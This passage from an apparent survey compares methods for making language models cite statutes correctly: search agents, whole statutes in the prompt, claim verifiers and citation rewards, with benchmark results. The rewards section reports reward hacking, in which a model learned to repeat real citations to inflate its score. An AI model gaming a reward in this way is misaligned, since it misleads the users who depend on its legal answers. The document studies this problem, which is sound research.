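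Even these signals blocked many sound questions when used as a filter. Wagner set thresholds so that each model would answer fewer than 15% of the false-premise questions. Four of the five models met this limit, but they then answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. The questions were not about law, and larger models may separate sound and false premises better. But the result shows that a strict limit can block many good answers when the underlying score is weak.

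### What a second opinion costs

When two models make different mistakes, one can be used to check the other. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent everything else to a person. This added about 1% to the cost of running the model.

| Share of all items | Gemini alone | With agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
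| Needless review, with a correct statement available | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct outcome | 78.5% | 78.0% |

In the last row, an item also counts as correct if the system flags it and no statement was right. The check appears to have almost no downside there because more of these flags made up for the loss of correct answers that Gemini alone would have given.

Requiring agreement prevents nine wrong citations per 100 items and adds about ten needless reviews. It is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as a needless review. This is almost certainly true for a lawyer preparing a court filing, because a review takes minutes and a wrong citation can lead to sanctions. But when a tenant uses a public chatbot with no lawyer behind it, no one reviews the flagged question, so a needless refusal leaves the tenant without an answer, perhaps with a notice deadline approaching.

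## Search agents, whole statutes in the prompt and checks after writing, from 2025

The basic pipeline searches only once, so if it misses Article 31 of the invented Housing Code, the student's answer will be incomplete. Since 2025, developers have changed this design by letting the model search repeatedly, putting whole statutes into the prompt, or checking the answer after the model has written it.

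### How an agent answers the student

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a search, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. This repeats until the model outputs an answer or reaches a limit.

Suppose an agent can run a keyword search that returns two articles, and can look up an article by number and date. The student asks how to end the lease and wants to give notice today.

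| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search for "end student lease" | Articles 14 and 9 |
| 2 | search for "lessee higher education terminate tenancy notice" | Articles 12 and 20 |
| 3 | look up Article 31 as it stands today | notice by letter or email; the period starts on the first of the next month |
| 4 | answer, citing Articles 12 and 31 | |

A single search would have returned only the rules on furniture and deposits. Step 2 works only if the model detects that these rules don't answer the question, and step 3 only if it follows the reference in Article 12. An agent that stopped after step 2 would give the right notice period but not the date it starts.

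The tools also limit what an agent can find. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 14 tools for Chinese law, including a statute search, a lookup by article number and a web search. Neither statute tool accepts a date, and the instructions describe the statutes in them as currently in force. An agent with tools like these could find the old registered-letter rule for a notice given in November 2024 only by searching the web. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes other systems that check jurisdiction and date before they answer.

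Some developers fix the order of the steps in advance. In one design by Prior and colleagues, a model first names the statute that applies, and a program filters its sections by date. The system then selects sections either by embedding or through the table of contents. Using the table of contents is closer to how legal experts navigated the Belgian codes.

### What repeated search gains and costs

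*Can LLMs Time Travel?* evaluates LegalSearch-R1, a 7-billion-weight agent that looks up Chinese statutes in a local collection and searches the web. It averaged 55.9 points over seven legal tasks, compared with 39.2 for the best general research agent and 50.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model. One task is to recite an article, which is easy for an agent that can look it up. Without that task, LegalSearch-R1 still beat the research agent by a third but was roughly level with DeepSeek-V3.2. On unfamiliar fields and examinations, it scored 63.7, compared with 66.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent also had special training, so these results do not isolate the effect of repeated search.

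Hariri and Ho found that asking a one-pass system to reason step by step and extract citations hardly changed its 65.6% accuracy on questions about American unemployment law. STARA, which reads every provision that passes its filter, later reached 83% on questions from the same benchmark, so reading more provisions seems to have helped.

LabourCrew, Faria and colleagues' system for the Bangladesh Labour Act, follows the links between provisions. A parser splits the act by its numbering. Each *proviso*, a clause that qualifies a rule, becomes a separate chunk linked to that rule. A planning component writes up to four queries and sets how many links to follow, from one for a simple lookup to three for a question that combines provisions. A later component can trigger another search if it detects missing evidence.

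The table compares LabourCrew with three other retrieval methods on 500 questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. HyDE uses a language model to draft a hypothetical answer, then uses that draft as the search query.

| System | Share of the reference answer found in the retrieved text | Relevance of the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| LabourCrew | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| LabourCrew without following links | 84.4% | 84.4% |
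| HyDE | 90.5% | 86.1% |
| Graph-RAG | 90.2% | 84.2% |
| Hierarchical RAG | 89.8% | 85.3% |

Following links clearly matters within LabourCrew, but HyDE found almost as much of the reference answer without following any. LabourCrew's main advantage is that it retrieves less irrelevant text. It rarely searched more than once, averaging 1.05 rounds per question, so the results provide little evidence about the value of repeated search. LabourCrew took 24 seconds per question on average, compared with 18 for a version that used only embedding search.

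Searching several times need not take more computation than one larger search. *LegalMALR* averaged two searches per question with 30 candidates each, about the same total as a one-pass system that retrieves 60. The text the model reads and writes between searches adds more computation than the searches do.

*AgenticRAG* (2026) measured token use outside law. On a benchmark of difficult searches, its agent used 52,300 tokens per question, 2.6 times as many as a single search, and raised recall at 1 from 8% to 50%. On long financial reports, it used 114,800 tokens, 7.8 times as many as a single search. Letting the agent send several queries at once reduced its tool calls by 29%, and *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) also recommends parallel searches. The ten-round search on Greek bar questions used 618,000 tokens, so token use depends heavily on how much text the agent reads in each round.

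### A whole statute in the prompt

For a short act, a developer can skip the search and put the entire text into the prompt. The Housing Code would easily fit, and the model would always have both Article 12 and Article 31, though it would still have to find them in the text. Models in the Greek bar examination benchmark had trouble citing the governing articles even with the right chapters in the prompt.

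For NitiBench, Akarajaradwong and colleagues put 35 Thai financial laws, about 1.2 million tokens, into the prompt of Google's Gemini and marked the start of each section. Gemini could answer questions this way but did much worse than systems with retrieval. The researchers suspect that very long prompts degrade its performance. The model was apparently Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the gap may be smaller today.

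Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which longer prompts lowered performance even when retrieval was perfect. But length may not be the only problem, because some questions are hard even with very little text. When the prompt contained only the gold sections, answers in NitiBench scored 94 out of 100 for covering the reference answer on commercial law but 52 on tax law, where 46% of the answers contradicted the reference.

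The Thai laws average about 34,000 tokens each, so a model with a one-million-token limit could take about 29 of them. A national corpus is far too large to fit. The German benchmark GPBam has 113,362 provisions, and its case texts take about two tokens per word. At that rate, even if provisions averaged only 50 words, the corpus would have about 11 million tokens.

An operator could include only the relevant statutes in the prompt, but would need a way to select them. The reference solution to a typical GPBam case cites provisions from twelve statutes. About 39% of the provisions cited are state law, and a corpus of federal law alone would contain at most 54% of the gold provisions.

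Full-text prompts are therefore most practical for questions about one act or a small group of acts. The Ontario tenancy law used to compare training and retrieval, which has 358 sections, and the Bangladesh Labour Act would probably each fit in a long prompt, but neither study tested this. Long prompts also require considerable computation. A prompt of 1.2 million tokens is about 23 times as long as everything the agent in AgenticRAG processed for an average difficult search, although an operator can reuse part of the computation for later questions.

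### Checking citations after writing

A program can also check each claim in a finished answer by looking up whether the cited article exists and is in force. A language model can judge whether the article's text entails the claim. The table applies these checks to possible claims in an answer to the student.

| Claim | Exists? | In force today? | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A student must give six weeks' notice (Article 47)" | no | – | – |
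| "A lessee must send a registered letter (old Article 31)" | yes | no | yes |
| "A student must give six months' notice (Article 12)" | yes | yes | no |
| "The lessee of a family dwelling may leave on three months' notice (Article 20)" | yes | yes | yes |
| "A student may leave on two months' notice (Article 12)", without the starting date | yes | yes | yes |

The last two claims pass every check, even though one is about the wrong kind of tenancy and the other leaves out part of the answer. When a claim fails a check, the system can rewrite it, remove it or withhold the answer.

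### The Vietnamese verifier

In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law*, Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier that rewrites faulty claims. They used 231 questions in Vietnamese and English and a corpus of 953 articles. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote each answer from five retrieved articles, and GPT-4o-mini split it into claims.

A program then checked whether the cited article was among the five, and whether the claim ignored words in the article that signal a duty or an exception. If a claim passed, GPT-4o-mini labelled it as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the article. Qwen3-8B made one attempt to rewrite claims that cited an unretrieved article or contradicted the cited one. Claims that missed a condition or lacked support stayed unchanged, because Nguyen and colleagues feared that rewriting a claim with a missing condition might introduce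 a different error.

| Setup | Answers with every claim supported | Answers rewritten | Rewritten answers that scored better | Rewritten answers that scored worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese throughout | 26.5% | 14.8% | 64.7% | 17.6% |
| English question, translated for the search | 19.0% | 24.2% | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| English question, Vietnamese articles | 18.7% | 28.3% | 50.8% | 16.9% |
| English question, translated articles | 21.6% | 21.2% | 42.9% | 14.3% |

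Most answers that failed a check therefore reached the user unchanged. In the Vietnamese setup, 73.5% of answers had at least one claim not marked as supported, but the system rewrote only 14.8%. Across all answers in the three English setups, the citation score rose by 0.02 to 0.03 out of 1, and no other aspect of the answers reliably improved.

One answer listed the information an employee must give an employer but left out the consequences of giving false information. The verifier flagged the omission but took no further action, as designed. In another case, the original answer was fine, but the rewrite turned its citations into a long repetition of article numbers.

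Even the study's example of a successful correction is doubtful. The question was whether the wage for a new job must reach a certain percentage of the old wage. The original answer was at least 85% of the wage for the old job, which the rewrite changed to 85% of the wage for the job done during probation. But Article 29 of Vietnam's 2019 Labour Code does set a minimum of 85% of the old wage when an employer moves an employee to other work. The verifier may have made a correct answer wrong by checking it against the article on probation.

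This can happen because the verifier treats the retrieved articles as the right ones, so an answer that faithfully follows the wrong article can still score well. On average, the five retrieved articles included only 36–40% of the gold articles. In the setup with translated articles, recall was 21% on the harder questions and 43% on the rest, yet the harder questions did not get lower automatic scores.

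The verifier does not check dates either. The corpus contains the 2019 code and a consolidated version from 2026, and 221 article numbers occur in both. The gold citations do not name the statute, and the average article number in them occurs in about six of the corpus's 20 texts. Two graduate students with legal training rated 108 answers, and their ratings for factual grounding tended to be lower where the automatic score for support was higher (correlation −0.35). This suggests that the automatic score is a poor measure of quality, although the two raters agreed only moderately.

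### LabourCrew's ledger and trust score

LabourCrew restricts what its components can cite before it checks their claims. One component argues for the worker, another argues for the employer, and a third explains the governing rule. They have no search tool and can cite only provisions that the search has placed on a shared list, the *ledger*. When the two advocates could search for themselves in an experiment, 6.4% of claims were unsupported, compared with 1.2% in the normal system.

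A program gives each claim a trust score:

trust = 0.35 × validity + 0.25 × fidelity + 0.20 × provenance + 0.20 × confidence

Validity is the share of cited provisions that the search retrieved, and fidelity is the share of quotations that appear word for word in the cited text. Provenance depends on how the search found the provisions, and confidence is the advocate's own estimate. The system accepts claims above a threshold calibrated on labelled examples.

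Suppose an advocate claims "A student must give six months' notice" and quotes "may terminate the tenancy at any time" from Article 12. The article is on the ledger and the quotation is exact, so validity and fidelity are both 1. If provenance and confidence are both 0.9, the score is 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.96, the same score the correct claim of two months would get.

Another component, the Trust Auditor, uses a language model to look for contradictions and missing provisions. It can trigger another search, but in the calibrated version only the numerical score decides whether a claim is accepted, so a contradiction the auditor finds would not block the claim by itself. Finally, a citation checker removes claims whose quotations do not match the text.

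| Checks in use | Citation errors | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 8.9% |
| Citation checker | 15.8% | 7.5% |
| Trust Auditor | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| Both | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The fall in citation errors is to be expected, because the figure counts citations that fail the system's own checks and should be close to zero once the system has applied them. Human ratings are more independent. Two evaluators, one of them an expert in labour law, gave a sample of answers an average of 4.6 out of 5 for correctness and 4.5 for completeness. Faria and colleagues do not give the sample size or measure how well the evaluators agreed.

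LabourCrew released an answer to 99% of the questions, all of which can be answered from the act. On questions that combine provisions, 80% of important claims were accepted, compared with 95% on simple lookups. The links cover only references within a chapter, so the system can miss a decisive exception in another chapter. It also uses a single snapshot of the act and treats it as complete and current, so a claim based on an outdated provision would pass every check.

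Another risk of using many components is that one failure can stop the whole process. Without supervision, 14.2% of runs failed. A supervising program that isolates failures and retries the affected component reduced this to 1.0%.

### Rewards for correct citations

Developers can also train a model to cite better in the first place. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, used this reward:

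reward = format + in-prompt + citation F1 + answer quality

The format reward gives an answer up to 1 point for following the required layout. If the layout is correct, the answer gets 0.5 points for citing only sections from the prompt. If it also cites only those sections, it gets up to 1 point based on the F1 between its citations and the gold sections. Answer quality is scored separately.

Suppose the prompt contains all five articles of the Housing Code, the gold articles are 12 and 31, and four answers are equally good apart from their citations. The *advantage* in the last column is an answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

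| Cited articles | Format | In prompt | Citation F1 | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 31 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.50 | +1.04 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.17 | +0.45 |
| 12 and 14 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | +0.15 |
| 47 (nonexistent) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.64 |

Training makes the first three answers more likely and the last one less likely. The third benefits despite its useless citation to Article 14 because its reward is above the group's average. The citation reward does not measure whether the cited articles support the answer, so only the answer-quality part of the reward can penalise an answer that cites the right articles but misstates them.

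The table shows results for OpenThaiGPT, a Thai model with 7 billion weights. Coverage measures how much of the reference answer the model's answer includes. The training questions were about commercial law, so the tax questions test whether the skill transfers.

| Training | Citation F1, commercial law | Coverage, commercial law | Citation F1, tax law | Coverage, tax law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
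| Example answers | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Citation reward only | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Citations and similarity to the reference answer | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Citations and a language-model judge | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

On commercial law, rewarding only citations improved the citations but made the answers slightly worse. Adding a reward for answer quality improved both, and the citations even more. On tax law, the gains were small and uneven, and citations got worse for another model, Qwen2.5. The search also missed so many gold tax sections that even a perfect reader could have reached an F1 of only 0.48. Training cost about $85 with the similarity reward and $216 with the judge.

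Requiring the model to list its citations before the answer, rather than after it, also lowered citation F1 on commercial law from 0.70 to 0.65. This is some evidence against the idea that citing first will make a model rely on its sources.

A poorly designed reward can produce more citations without improving the answer. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a model was rewarded for the share of its citations that referred to real statutes. It learned to repeat the real ones, and the average number of citations per answer rose from 3.2 to 12.5. For example, if an answer cites the real Article 12 and an invented Article 47, half of its citations are real. Citing Article 12 nine more times raises the share to 10 out of 11, but the invented citation remains. A revised training method limited the average to 4.3 citations and gave better results on the legal task.

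*Better Call Reward* (2026) trains a model on a deliberately superficial reward that adds up scores for the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. *LexReward* (2026) reports that rewarding only the correct outcome improved final answers, but the stated legal basis stayed the same or got worse.

### From invented articles to the wrong paragraph

LexAgentHallu tests where agents go wrong along the way to an answer. Zhou and colleagues collected 3,414 questions on Chinese law and defined 27 types of error, 19 about the law and eight about the agent's process. Four types concern the legal source:

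| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented source | citing Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles |
| Real source, wrong content | citing Article 1062, on joint marital property, for joint marital debts |
| Wrong rank | using a local regulation to override a statute |
| Wrong part of the article | citing paragraph 2 of Article 142 instead of paragraph 1 |

Checking that a cited article exists would catch citations to nonexistent articles, but not other legal errors such as wrong deadlines and missing exceptions. Process errors include settling on a conclusion too early, searching with the wrong article number, and reading only the first of five retrieved statutes.

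A language model checked each run, including the intermediate steps, against a list of possible errors prepared for the question. The table gives the share of runs with at least one error. ReAct alternates between short reasoning steps and actions. LawThinker adds a stage for verifying the sources it finds, and LRAS is a family of models trained to search for legal information.

| Agent | Any error | Legal error | Process error |
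|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ReAct | 89.0% | 87.9% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4, ReAct | 90.9% | 90.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.4, LawThinker | 90.9% | 90.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, ReAct | 91.6% | 87.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LawThinker | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| LRAS, 14 billion weights | 91.1% | 90.9% | 58.0% |

Zhou and colleagues kept a fixed-answer question only if six other models had each failed it in all four attempts, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary legal questions. The rates are also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, because one error is enough to fail a long run. If the judge made 20 independent checks per run, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an error, it would find fault with 64% of flawless runs.

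The judge's decisions agreed with those of legal experts 87% of the time, and it found 26% to 36% of the applicable types of legal error in an average run, so false alarms probably don't explain all of the errors. The rates combine many types of error, so they do not show how often agents invented an article or cited the wrong paragraph. The comparison includes only agents, so it cannot show whether a single search would have led to fewer errors.

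Correct answers often came with faulty reasoning. An answer could give the right notice period, for example, but cite the wrong article for it. Among correct answers to questions with a fixed answer, 68% on average contained at least one legal error and 37% at least one process error. GPT-5.4 with ReAct had the lowest share with a legal error of any agent, but that was still 61%.

### Results with newer models

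Most of these tests used models that are now old or small. LabourCrew's components ran on GPT-4o-mini, the Vietnamese system combined GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3-8B, and the Thai training study used models with 7 billion parameters. The strongest models tested in LexAgentHallu, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are more recent but no longer the latest.

NitiBench+ is the closest test of a recent frontier model on statutory questions with citations. Searching Thai law raised Claude Fable 5.1's score there by only 0.38 points out of 10. Without retrieval, the legal opinions of GPBam's 32 models, which include Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 4.8 and 76.4 out of 100. Models that cited more of the provisions in the reference solution also wrote better opinions (correlation 0.94). Zubaer and colleagues tested retrieval with only seven models, which they chose for cost, so the small gains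 they found may not apply to the strongest models.

Better models should make fewer mistakes when they use tools and rewrite claims, and LexAgentHallu gives some support for this. Process errors occurred in 93% of LawThinker's runs with the small Qwen3.5-9B and in 46% of its runs with GPT-5.4. Legal errors fell much less, from 94% to 90%. A stronger model also cannot look up an old version of an article that its tools do not contain, and a verifier cannot check a claim against an exception that the search never found.
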